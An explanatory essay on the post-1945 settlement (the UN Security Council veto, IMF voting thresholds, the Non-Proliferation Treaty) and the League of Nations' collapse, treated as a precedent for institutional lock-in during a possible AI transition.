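# The post-1945 international settlement as a precedent for institutions founded during the AI transition

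## What was settled after 1945, and why people planning for AI study it

The post-1945 settlement is the set of international rules that a small group of states, chiefly the victors of the Second World War, wrote between 1944 and 1968. It has three parts: the Charter of the United Nations (1945), the Bretton Woods agreements that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank (1944), and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), which governs who may lawfully hold nuclear weapons. Each gave a few states special rights and a say over any change to the rules. Those rights still stand in 2026. Some researchers who expect advanced AI to bring a new round of international institutions now study the settlement as a precedent, because they think the first version of a rule may last.

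Fifty states signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco in June 1945. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, which mostly makes recommendations. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms. The other five (the permanent five) are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any one of them can veto, or block, a substantive decision by voting against it. Vetoes defeated seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed another, on the Strait of Hormuz, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

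The IMF lends to governments in economic crisis and monitors the economies of its 191 members. The World Bank finances development in low- and middle-income countries. Richer members have more votes in both. An IMF member's votes depend largely on its quota, the financial share the Fund assigns it, which roughly tracks the size of its economy. Most daily business passes with half the votes, but major decisions need 85%, and the United States holds 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. The United States can therefore block any major decision. Amending the World Bank's founding articles also takes 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*. The United States held 16.05% of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, according to the World Bank's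 *United States* (2026), so it can block amendments there too.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its 191 parties into two classes. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the UN disarmament office's edition of the text, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that met this definition are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, though the first nuclear test came three weeks after they signed the Charter. The five promise not to pass the weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire them and accept international inspection. The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,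 pointed out that the legal obligations remain, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### Vetoes, thresholds and ways out

Five named states hold a veto in the Security Council, whatever happens to their economies or armies. The American veto at the IMF comes from weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, combined with an 85% supermajority requirement. All the other members together hold only 83.51% of the votes. The United States could lose this veto without any amendment if its share fell to 15%. American governments have let the US share shrink over the years to make room for new members while protecting the veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

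The 85% rule that gives the United States a veto at the IMF also makes it harder for the United States, like every other member, to get proposals passed. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, cites earlier work by the economist Dennis Leech using a power index, a measure of how often one member's votes would turn a failing proposal into a passing one. The United States scored well above its nominal share of the votes, but its score falls steeply as the threshold rises, because many other coalitions can also block a proposal that needs nearly all the votes.

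An entrenched rule is one that can change only with the consent of the states it favours. The power to block ordinary decisions does not by itself give those states this protection. All three parts of the settlement contain an entrenched rule. Amending the Charter requires the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires that of every nuclear-weapon state in it. Amending the IMF's founding articles requires three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, a threshold that cannot be met without the United States.

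Members that cannot change the rule can turn to their outside option, which is whatever they can achieve without the institution. China is the obvious case. Its share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its share of the votes in the IMF and the World Bank did not keep up. In 2016 it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds 26.4% of the votes, more than any other member. The Congressional Research Service reports that many observers see China's frustration over its voting share as one of the motives. An outside option like this may frighten the favoured states into reform, or it may relieve the pressure on them by giving dissatisfied members somewhere else to go.

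### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that an early choice shapes later ones, so a different start would have led to a different outcome. The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates it with railway track in *Path Dependence*. The English engineer George Stephenson built early railways to a width of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had used it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers since have usually favoured a wider track. But wheels must fit track, and each new line gains by matching its neighbours, so more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width.

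Political scientists have used the term "path dependence" loosely, sometimes to mean little more than that history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues for a narrower sense: each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder. He borrows an illustration from mathematics, in which an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the proportion of red balls, and so the chance of drawing red next, rises from 1/2 to 2/3, or about 17 percentage points. After a second red, it is 3/4. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes the proportion by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The proportion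 always settles, but nobody can predict beforehand where, and the early draws influence the result most.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose criticism Puffert sets out, doubt that bad outcomes persist this way. They argue that people who can foresee a better arrangement, and can coordinate, have every incentive to move to it, and that if they don't, the move probably isn't worth making. Puffert replies that people often lack foresight, and that path dependence also determines who wins and who loses, which a test of overall efficiency leaves out. The second reply seems stronger for international institutions, because a state with a veto can refuse a rule that would leave it worse off, even if everyone sees that the rule is fairer and knows how to adopt it.

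However, a rule that has lasted is not necessarily path-dependent, since the powerful might write the same rule again today. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, a short study they describe as tentative, judge that some form of veto was close to inevitable in 1945, but that France's permanent seat could easily not have been created. If they are right, the French seat is a much better example of path dependence than the veto.

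Lock-in is a stronger idea. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their definition, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out, and far fewer outcomes have any serious probability afterwards. Human extinction would qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as the point at which key aspects of civilisation become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it is often hard to say who is supposed to be unable to make the change.

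William MacAskill, another philosopher, calls theirs the best definition he knows, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in some of the cases that worry him most, people in power could change course at any time and never do. The definition also does not require anything to stay fixed. An event may settle which of two powers dominates the world, for example, and that power's government may then change many times. And because no sharp line separates a "significant" fall in uncertainty from a smaller one, there is no clear boundary between lock-in and ordinary path dependence. MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future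 is likely to be.

The veto fits his complaint rather well, since the permanent five could agree to give it up at any time. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are concerned with features that might persist for millions of years, and the veto has lasted about eighty years.

### Why expect new institutions during the AI transition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as people can. The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work, research and enforcement that people do now. An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that better systems do better research and produce still better systems.

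New institutions are likely in that period partly because states may want an agreement on how to use the technology. Van der Merwe and Hadshar give this as their motive for studying the Charter. MacAskill argues that if capabilities grow faster and faster, a small lead could soon become decisive, and a country or alliance that gained such a lead would probably try to protect its position. Rivals would have reason to seek binding promises before that happened, while they still had bargaining power. MacAskill also thinks that some treaties would appeal to both sides as a way to avoid the waste of economic conflict or war.

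Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could think much faster than people do, and that if wars and shifts of power sped up to match, a leader might live through several lifetimes' worth of upheaval. Even leaders who cared only about surviving and keeping their jobs would then want more stable arrangements, perhaps including central enforcement of international agreements. Their paper is mostly about feasibility, and they see disagreement between states as a bigger obstacle than cost. All of these arguments depend on rapid progress. If AI advanced slowly, or several countries stayed level with one another, there would be less urgency to found new institutions.

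Eighty years of diplomatic history matter to people who think in millions of years partly because of what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for only ten years could use them to secure twenty more, and those twenty to secure forty, without needing a permanent arrangement at the start. On this view, a founding rule could matter a great deal even if it lasts only through the AI transition, because its beneficiaries would still be in place when stronger means of entrenchment, such as AI systems that enforce a treaty, became available. Founding rules can last for decades, as the post-1945 rules have.

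That makes the settlement worth examining, but leaves open what it is a precedent for. Did it fix a distribution of power in place? If so, was this because of the amendment rules, the growing difficulty of starting again, or the continued strength of the favoured states? And would that mechanism work the same way for an institution founded during the AI transition, when its members' strength might change within a few years?

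### Existence, formal rules and influence

The answer to the first question depends on what is supposed to have frozen. An organisation's existence (its members, staff and budget), its formal rules and its influence over events can each last without the others.

The Charter still contains rules that have lost their effect. It provides for a Military Staff Committee to help direct armed forces that members would supply to the UN. Cold War tensions had made the committee effectively defunct by 1948, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar, but the articles on it remain. In other cases, practice has changed without a change to the text. The list of permanent members of the Security Council still includes "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the People's Republic of China and Russia now occupy those seats. The text also requires the "concurring votes"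 of the permanent members for decisions of substance, but the Council lets a resolution pass when one of them abstains.

A state's influence can also extend well beyond its formal rights. Diplomats call it a "pocket veto" when a permanent member's threat to veto a draft keeps it from reaching a vote or gets it weakened first. Security Council Report notes that such cases are missing from the statistics and very hard to document, so a count of vetoes understates the veto's effect. Several studies suggest that American allies tend to get more favourable programmes from the IMF and the World Bank than other countries do, and by custom an American has always run the World Bank.

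The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard it is to judge an institution's influence, even when its existence and rules are clear. In the 2026 review, the nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament talks. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals had expired that February. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty's central bargain as under severe strain, but calls the treaty's record on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons impressive, since far fewer states have them than analysts in the 1960s feared.

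## Why the League of Nations collapsed and the United Nations did not, 1919–1946

The League of Nations was the first standing organisation whose members promised to act together against any member that went to war in breach of its rules. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, formed part of the treaties that ended the First World War and took effect on 10 January 1920. The United States refused to join, and by the end of 1939 Japan, Germany and Italy had left and the League had expelled the Soviet Union. By contrast, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council still belong to the UN after 81 years.

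### The Covenant and the Charter compared

Like the UN, the League had an Assembly of all its members, a smaller Council and a permanent staff. The differences between their rules may have affected whether each survived. The League's rules below come from *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, an annotated edition from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, and the UN's come from the Charter as the UN publishes it today.

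| | League Covenant | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent Council seats | For the chief victors of 1918; the Council could add others if a majority of the Assembly agreed | For five named states; adding another takes an amendment |
| Council decisions | Every member present had to agree, except on procedure | Nine votes out of fifteen, with a veto for the permanent five except on procedure |
| A state's vote in its own case | Did not count when the Council or Assembly reported on a dispute | A party must abstain on peaceful settlement, but may vote on sanctions and force |
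| Sanctions | Every member owed them at once against a state that went to war in breach of the Covenant | Members owe them once the Security Council decides |
| Military force | The Council could recommend it | The Security Council can order it, using forces that members agree to supply |
| Expulsion | By all the other Council members present | By two-thirds of the Assembly, if the Security Council recommends it |
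| Amendment | All Council members and a majority of the Assembly had to ratify; a state that refused ceased to be a member | Two-thirds of members must ratify, including the permanent five; the change then binds everyone |
| Withdrawal | On two years' notice, with all obligations met | No provision |

The League's Covenant gave every state represented at a meeting a veto over most decisions, though people often describe the League as having no great-power veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, for instance, report that the US Congress gave the lack of a veto as its reason for keeping the country out. But the Covenant did not protect a powerful state when it was the one accused. Its vote did not count in a report on its own dispute, and the duty to cut off trade with an aggressor arose without a vote. Under the UN Charter, members have no such duty until the Security Council identifies a threat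 to the peace, and a permanent member that is causing the threat can veto that finding.

The Covenant was also more flexible than the UN Charter about permanent seats. The Council gave one to Germany in 1926 and another to the Soviet Union in 1934 without amending the Covenant, and it raised the number of elected seats from four to eleven. This flexibility also had drawbacks. Brazil wanted a permanent seat too, and in June 1926, while the members were preparing to admit Germany, it gave notice that it would leave the League.

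The League's Covenant, much like the UN Charter, was hard to amend, because no change could take effect unless every state on the Council ratified it. A few modest amendments took effect in 1924 and 1926. A 1921 proposal would have let the Council advise on whether a state had broken the Covenant and recommend a date for sanctions to begin, but too few states ratified it. The amendment rule did not preserve the League, because the great powers that disliked the Covenant left instead of trying to rewrite it.

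### How the League lost the great powers

President Woodrow Wilson championed the League, but the United States could join only if two-thirds of the Senate approved the peace treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty by 53 votes to 38 in 1919. In 1920 it voted 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of two-thirds, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*.

Besides internationalists and isolationists, the Senate had a large group of members who would have joined the League on conditions, according to Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight*, an article in a history magazine. The Republican leader Henry Cabot Lodge listed conditions in his *Reservations with Regard to the Treaty*, which required at least three of the four main allies to accept them. Under the first, the United States alone would judge whether it had met its obligations and was therefore free to leave.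 The Senate backed this demand by 50 to 35, according to a roll-call record, Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*. Under another reservation, which passed by 54 to 26 (Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*), the United States would accept no duty to protect other countries by armed force or "any form of economic discrimination". Wilson would not accept Lodge's terms.

Japan was the first great power to leave. Its army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, on 18 September 1931. That October, Japan cast the only vote against a Council resolution asking it to withdraw its troops, which was enough to defeat the resolution under the unanimity rule. The case later went to the Assembly under a procedure that excluded Japan's vote. On 24 February 1933, after an inquiry led by the British peer Lord Lytton, the Assembly found against Japan, with only Japan opposed. Members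 agreed not to recognise Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria, but imposed no sanctions. Japan complained of the Assembly's "gross errors" and gave notice of withdrawal a month later.

Germany gave notice in October 1933 that it would leave the League, although the League had made no ruling against it. A conference in Geneva had been trying since February 1932 to agree on limits to armaments. Germany, which the peace treaty had largely disarmed, demanded equal rights, and the other main powers promised these in principle in December 1932. Hitler came to power the next month. Nine months later his government left the conference, saying that the heavily armed states would not disarm, and gave the League notice within days. The two-year notice period made little difference, because Germany stopped attending at once.

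Italy invaded Ethiopia, another League member, in October 1935. Within days the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and this time members did impose sanctions. They stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned exports of rubber, tin, aluminium and several other materials to Italy, but not oil, coal or steel. Britain and France left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italy had conquered Ethiopia by May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July. In December 1937 Italy gave notice that it would leave the League, and it paid its contributions for two more years without taking part in the League's activities.

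President Franklin Roosevelt drew a harsh lesson from this. Liebmann, in *The ‘Five Policemen’ Revisited*, quotes a wartime record in which Roosevelt says he had begged France to close the canal, but the matter went to the League, which "in the end did nothing". His judgment was unfair to the League, which had imposed sanctions, but it helps explain why he wanted a few great powers to be able to act immediately.

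The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939 and refused to attend when the Assembly met to hear Finland's appeal. On 14 December the Assembly condemned the attack and the Council, meeting for the last time, expelled the Soviet Union, with China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstaining.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar give a standard account of the League's failure, which lists weak enforcement and too much reliance on consensus among the League's faults. The unanimity rule did delay the League over Manchuria. But in all three wars the League eventually reached a formal verdict against a great power. The trouble came when members had to decide how much they would risk to enforce that verdict.

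The League survived on paper throughout the Second World War. It had registered 4,834 treaties by December 1945, according to the Office of the Historian. A final Assembly dissolved it in April 1946. The Covenant had no article on dissolution, so the delegates relied on the Assembly's general power to deal with anything in the League's sphere of action. They said they were dissolving the League because the UN now existed for similar purposes and most League members already belonged to it.

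### What the UN took over

The League's last secretary-general, Sean Lester, attended the San Francisco conference in 1945 and was seated in the last row of the gallery. Jackson and O'Malley (2018), in *Rocking on its Hinges?*, use the scene to show how keen the UN's founders were to avoid association with a failure. But they also describe the UN quietly absorbing many of the League's organisations and experts, particularly in health and in economic and social policy. The League's final Assembly dissolved its court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, which the International Court of Justice replaced. The UN Charter even kept the League's duty to register treaties, in a modified form.

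Historians now pay much more attention to the League's work outside security. "People remember the League primarily as a security system that didn't work," the historian Susan Pedersen said in History News Network's *Columbia professor Susan Pedersen wins prize for history*. She studies the mandates, under which Britain, France and other states governed former German and Ottoman territories and reported to the League each year. The historian David Ekbladh told Tufts Now (2023) that the League's political failure had obscured its technical achievements, such as its work on public health, human trafficking, transport and world statistics. He noticed that Americans who supposedly had no dealings with the League were citing its publications throughout the interwar years.

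These historians make a good case that the League achieved more than its reputation suggests, but its technical work does not seem to have held the organisation together. Jackson and O'Malley say the League became an influential producer of expert knowledge especially in the 1930s, when the great powers were leaving. That work survived because another organisation could adopt it.

### Why did the permanent five stay?

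The UN included all the great powers, which the League never did. The League came closest between September 1934, when the Soviet Union joined, and March 1935, when Japan's notice of withdrawal expired. Six of the seven great powers of the time were then formally members, although Japan and Germany had already announced that they were leaving. This difference in membership is the usual explanation for why the League collapsed and the UN did not, but it explains little because it leaves open why the strong states joined the UN and stayed in it.

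Gladwyn Jebb, who led British planning for the UN, attributed the League's failure to relations among the great powers. He thought the League system was about as perfect as a human mind could devise, but "the only trouble about it was that it wouldn't work" (quoted by van der Merwe and Hadshar). The great powers disagreed on certain essential things, and he believed that no international machine, however perfect, would work until they agreed. The Cold War supports his view about keeping the peace but not a similar claim about an organisation's survival, because the UN carried on even though the great powers fell out within a few years of 1945.

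A veto like the Charter's might have kept some of the departing states in the League, because Italy could have blocked the sanctions against it and the Soviet Union could have blocked its own expulsion. In a House of Lords debate in October 1944, one speaker suggested that the Soviet Union wanted a veto partly because it remembered being expelled in December 1939 (Hansard, 1944).

A veto would not have kept Germany in the League, because Germany left without any ruling against it. It might not have kept Japan in either, since Japan left after the League condemned it and refused to recognise its conquest of Manchuria, and the UN General Assembly can vote to do both without the Security Council. The General Assembly condemned the Soviet Union over Hungary in 1956 and Russia over Ukraine in 2022, yet neither government left the UN. So the veto explains why permanent members have escaped UN sanctions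 and expulsion, but it can't be the only reason they have stayed after being condemned.

One episode suggests that the veto also gives the permanent members a reason to attend. Soviet delegates boycotted the Security Council in 1950 to protest who held China's seat. While they were away, the Council passed a resolution that a Soviet veto would have blocked, calling on UN members to help defend South Korea. The Soviet delegates returned that August.

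The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but this probably explains little of why the UN outlasted the League. Seventeen of the League's 63 members withdrew, while only Indonesia has ever announced that it was leaving the UN, in January 1965, and it returned the following year. Indonesia left despite the missing clause, and Germany left the League despite its two-year notice period. The IMF and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have both lasted for more than half a century even though they let members leave. An IMF member can leave as soon as it gives notice, and a party to the treaty can leave after three months if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Perhaps the missing clause made leaving the UN a slightly less obvious form of protest.

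Nuclear deterrence, in which each side avoids war because it fears a nuclear attack in return, is a much harder explanation to test. The UN has never had to survive a world war among its permanent members, but the League was already losing its strongest members in peacetime. Japan and Germany gave notice of withdrawal in 1933, six years before the war in Europe. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapon until 1949, by which time the UN had survived the first years of the Cold War, so deterrence doesn't explain why the great powers stayed at the beginning. It may well explain why the UN later avoided a war that could have destroyed it, but the United States was also a member throughout those years, and the effects of deterrence and US membership are hard to separate.

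American commitment was new. Wertheim's *Instrumental Internationalism* argues that American officials and intellectuals decided between 1940 and 1942 that their country should lead the world long after the war, and came to see an international political organisation as an indispensable tool for doing so. Fisher (1938), in *A History of Europe*, called the American absence the gravest blow to the League, because economic sanctions could not work without American cooperation. The United States was the largest oil producer in the 1930s, so an oil embargo on Italy without American participation might have moved the trade to American companies.

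But American membership on Lodge's terms would not have solved that problem, since his reservations ruled out any duty to apply economic pressure. Britain and France could also have hurt Italy without Washington's help by closing the Suez Canal to its ships, but they chose not to. American commitment may help to explain why the UN started strongly, but it does not explain well why the Soviet Union stayed in an organisation that its main rival had done so much to design.

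The remaining explanation is that a strong state gives up very little by staying in the UN. Global Governance Forum's *A Brief History of Global Governance* says that the Soviet Union would accept only a "defanged, minimalist" UN, and a government has little to fear from an organisation that cannot act against it. But a weak organisation is also easy to leave. Latin American states made eleven of the League's seventeen withdrawals. The League hardly constrained most of them, and four of the eleven left owing contributions. Some may have thought the League wasn't worth even a modest subscription.

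Even when membership is a light burden, states stay only if they get some benefit from it. The veto is an obvious benefit for the permanent five. The benefits for other states came partly from a change of plan during the war. Morris, in *From ‘Peace by Dictation’ to International Organisation*, shows how American, British and Soviet leaders moved from a peace dictated by the great powers towards an organisation in which smaller states had a stake. He argues that the original scheme would have collapsed altogether in the Cold War. Vickery (2022), in *A Positive Peace*, adds that British planners looked beyond power politics and also wanted the UN to do economic and social work. With that work to do, the UN could continue when the great powers stopped cooperating.

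### Good design, or inability to act against the strong?

The UN's inability to act against powerful states was partly deliberate, so the two explanations overlap. The League ruled against Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union while they were members. None gave up its conquests as a result, and all three left or were expelled. The UN cannot impose sanctions on a permanent member without that member's consent, and all five permanent members still belong to it.

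The speaker in the Lords thought this conceded too much. He argued that if the great powers stood above the law, the new organisation could only conciliate them, or else it would enshrine the doctrine that might is right. His prediction has held up well for wars that the permanent members themselves start. The objection would be stronger if the League's equal treatment had protected anyone, but Manchuria and Ethiopia got little from it beyond a ruling in their favour.

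Nobody can say how much the veto contributed to the UN's survival, because there are only two organisations to compare and they differed in so many ways. It seems most plausible that the veto made membership safe for states that already wanted to belong, and gave them something to lose by leaving. If so, it was well designed for keeping rivals in one organisation, but much less so for stopping them from going to war.

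The League's last years suggest that the UN has also survived because nobody has so far built a replacement. The League's members did not dissolve it until more than six years after its Council last met, and by then the UN existed. A paralysed Security Council would not by itself end the UN either, because its members would need a replacement that enough powerful states preferred.

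## Writing the UN Charter and its veto, 1941–1945

The US State Department began planning a new world organisation in 1939, while the League of Nations still existed. By the time delegates met in San Francisco in April 1945 to write the Charter, four governments had agreed on most of its structure. They had also agreed early on that each of them should have some kind of veto, but they argued almost to the end about when a country could use it.

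### From the first plans to Dumbarton Oaks

Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, led the American planning. It made little progress until early 1942, when a special subcommittee took it up. The subcommittee met 45 times in nine months and sent Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar.

Meanwhile the Allies' public commitments were vague at first. In August 1941 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, called for a "wider and permanent system of general security". On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations, a wartime pact that gave the later organisation its name, as the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution* recounts. The commitment became explicit in October 1943, when the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China jointly declared that they wanted a permanent organisation open to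 all "peace-loving states".

The Allies had different organisations in mind. British planners wanted above all to commit the United States to European security, according to the historian Andrew Ehrhardt's *Dumbarton Oaks* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2024). Their first design placed a council of great powers, including France, above several regional bodies. When Roosevelt met the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, at Tehran in late 1943, Stalin suggested one organisation for Europe and another for the Far East. Roosevelt replied that the American public would not accept two, and Stalin eventually agreed to one. Soviet officials then drew up a plan for a council of four great powers, any of which could block action.

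*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) describes three levels of voting in the plan that the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, proposed in December 1943. A simple majority would settle procedural questions, and two-thirds would settle most others. For disputes and the use of force, Hull offered a choice between a three-quarters majority and the agreement of all four permanent members. A country involved in a dispute would have to abstain. Van der Merwe and Hadshar say the December draft already contained a great-power veto, but in James's account the veto was still only one of two options. Hull told Roosevelt that the drafters had not reached "definitive conclusions" on several crucial questions.

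The four governments negotiated a joint draft at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944. The talks took place in two rounds because the Soviet delegation refused to meet with the Chinese. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to negotiate with Japan's enemy. It also regarded the Republic of China as an American pet project rather than a great power, according to Engelsberg Ideas. The second round, with the Chinese, added nothing of substance to the draft.

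The draft provided for a General Assembly, a court, a secretariat and a Security Council of eleven members, five of them permanent. The Soviet delegation had wanted an organisation that dealt only with security, but accepted economic and social work as well. The delegations could not agree on voting in the Security Council, and the published draft listed the question as "still under consideration".

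### Could a great power vote on its own disputes?

The leaders of all four powers supported a veto in nearly all cases. They disagreed about whether a permanent member should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. Britain and China thought it should, while the Soviet Union insisted that it should not. James argues convincingly that people confuse this disagreement with the question of whether to have a veto at all when they say that Stalin forced the veto on reluctant Americans. James also thinks the Soviet stance was understandable, because in 1945 the United States and Britain could expect plenty of friends on the Council and the Soviet Union could expect none.

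Hull's 1943 plan had required abstention, but at the start of the Dumbarton Oaks talks the American delegation leaned towards the Soviet view, until the British persuaded it otherwise. In January 1945 Roosevelt said he was still worried about the Council taking up a dispute between the United States and Mexico without an American vote. He also had to think about the Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League. Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died that April, later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate. The journalist James Reston observed in 1946 that the Soviet government and the American Senate had both opposed weakening the veto, and that no group of nations could withstand the two together.

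Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945 on the rule now in the Charter, under which a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but may vote on sanctions and force. The formula was an American proposal that Britain had accepted in January, according to the US State Department's *List of papers*, a guide to its records from 1945. Within days of Yalta, American diplomats were discussing whether to tell the public that the formula was theirs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Stalin had imposed it.

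### The smaller states' challenge at San Francisco

The smaller states had seen none of this until the great powers published it. They arrived in San Francisco with hundreds of amendments, and Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the attack on the veto. A cable from Australia's Department of External Affairs (1945) describes two amendments he wanted. The first would have limited the veto to enforcement decisions. The second would have let members change the Charter over the objection of a single great power if the Assembly approved the change twice by a two-thirds majority that included three of the permanent five.

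Evatt accepted a veto "in a shooting-match", since the great powers would do most of the fighting, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match". This was a better argument than a general appeal to the equality of states because it conceded the great powers' strongest point, that nobody could expect them to fight a war they had voted against.

On 22 May the smaller states sent the conference's four sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) 23 questions about how the veto would work. The questions exposed a disagreement among the sponsors. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, insisted that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, while the State Department had said publicly that it could not. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins, who was in Moscow to talk about Poland, raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin asked Molotov what it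 was about, called it "an insignificant matter" and accepted the American position. Edward Stettinius, who had succeeded Hull and led the American delegation, believed the conference would have failed if Stalin had backed Molotov.

The sponsors conceded nothing more on the veto. In a joint statement, which the United Nations later reprinted in its guide to practice under Article 27, they argued that the veto had to cover even inquiries and recommendations, because these might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They added that the five permanent members could not act alone, because a decision needed seven of the eleven votes and therefore the support of at least two elected members.

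The smaller states had also asked who would decide whether a question was procedural, and so exempt from the veto. The sponsors replied that the Charter made this clear in most cases, but that if there was doubt, the decision would itself be subject to the veto. Lawyers call this the "double veto", because a permanent member can first veto a ruling that a question is procedural and then veto the proposal itself.

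The great powers also made threats. The Otago Daily Times' *San Francisco Talks* (1945) reported that two of the "Big Five" delegations were spreading word that the Soviet Union would not ratify the Charter if the conference changed the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told those at a meeting that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy and threw the pieces on the table.

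The Australian amendment to keep the veto out of peaceful settlement lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and five delegations absent. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, told his government that the vote was "remarkable evidence of general approval". New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba had supported him, and some abstainers, including Belgium, Canada and India, had earlier declared support for Australia's general position.

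He was probably right about what delegates thought. If all fifteen abstainers had voted with him, his side would have led by 25 to 20. But their abstentions suggest that the threats worked. When the committee voted on the veto itself, 30 states voted in favour, 15 abstained, and only Colombia and Cuba voted against. Iraq's delegate recalled at the UN General Assembly's *543rd Plenary Meeting* (1955) that most states had opposed the veto until they faced a choice of "either the veto or no United Nations".

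### How Articles 23, 27, 108 and 109 work

Article 23 names the Security Council's five permanent members and leaves the Assembly to elect the others. There were six elected members until an enlargement agreed in 1963, and there have been ten since. The Assembly is supposed to consider first how much a candidate contributes to peace and security, and then geographical balance. The first test resembles one of Australia's proposals.

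Under Article 27, a Council decision needs nine votes and no veto. The permanent five therefore need the support of at least four elected members, and any seven members can defeat a proposal by declining to vote for it. This has protected the elected members much less than the veto protects the permanent five, because seven governments have to act together.

Under Article 108, in Chapter XVIII of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it. With today's 193 members, each stage needs 129 states, so 65 refusals at either stage are enough to block an amendment.

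Article 109 allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. It offers a different way to propose changes, but the same states must ratify them.

| Step | What it needs with 193 members | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The Assembly adopts an amendment | 129 votes | 65 members |
| The amendment takes effect | 129 ratifications, including the permanent five | One permanent member, or 65 others |
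| Members call a review conference | 129 Assembly votes and any nine Security Council votes | 65 members, or seven Council members |
| The conference's changes take effect | Two-thirds of the conference, then 129 ratifications, including the permanent five | More than a third of the conference, one permanent member, or 65 others |

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment passes the General Assembly only if two-thirds of all members vote for it, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. For other important questions, the Charter requires only two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

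At this stage a permanent member has no veto, and the other members can outvote it. It can still block the amendment afterwards by not ratifying it, and because Article 108 sets no deadline, it can do this by taking no action. In the United States, ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so if all 100 vote, 34 of them could keep an amendment from taking effect for any UN member.

When the UN had its 51 original members, an amendment to the Charter needed the support of 34, so 18 could block it. As the membership grew, ordinary members needed a larger coalition to block a change, while any permanent member could still block one alone.

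### What was nearly inevitable, and what was not

A veto for the United States and the Soviet Union was nearly inevitable, because the US Senate and the Soviet government each made it a condition of joining. James thinks the UN needed at least three vetoes, including Britain's, to exist at all. But the negotiators discussed other numbers. Stalin would have preferred two, for the Soviet Union and the United States, and Roosevelt for a time wanted Brazil as a sixth permanent member.

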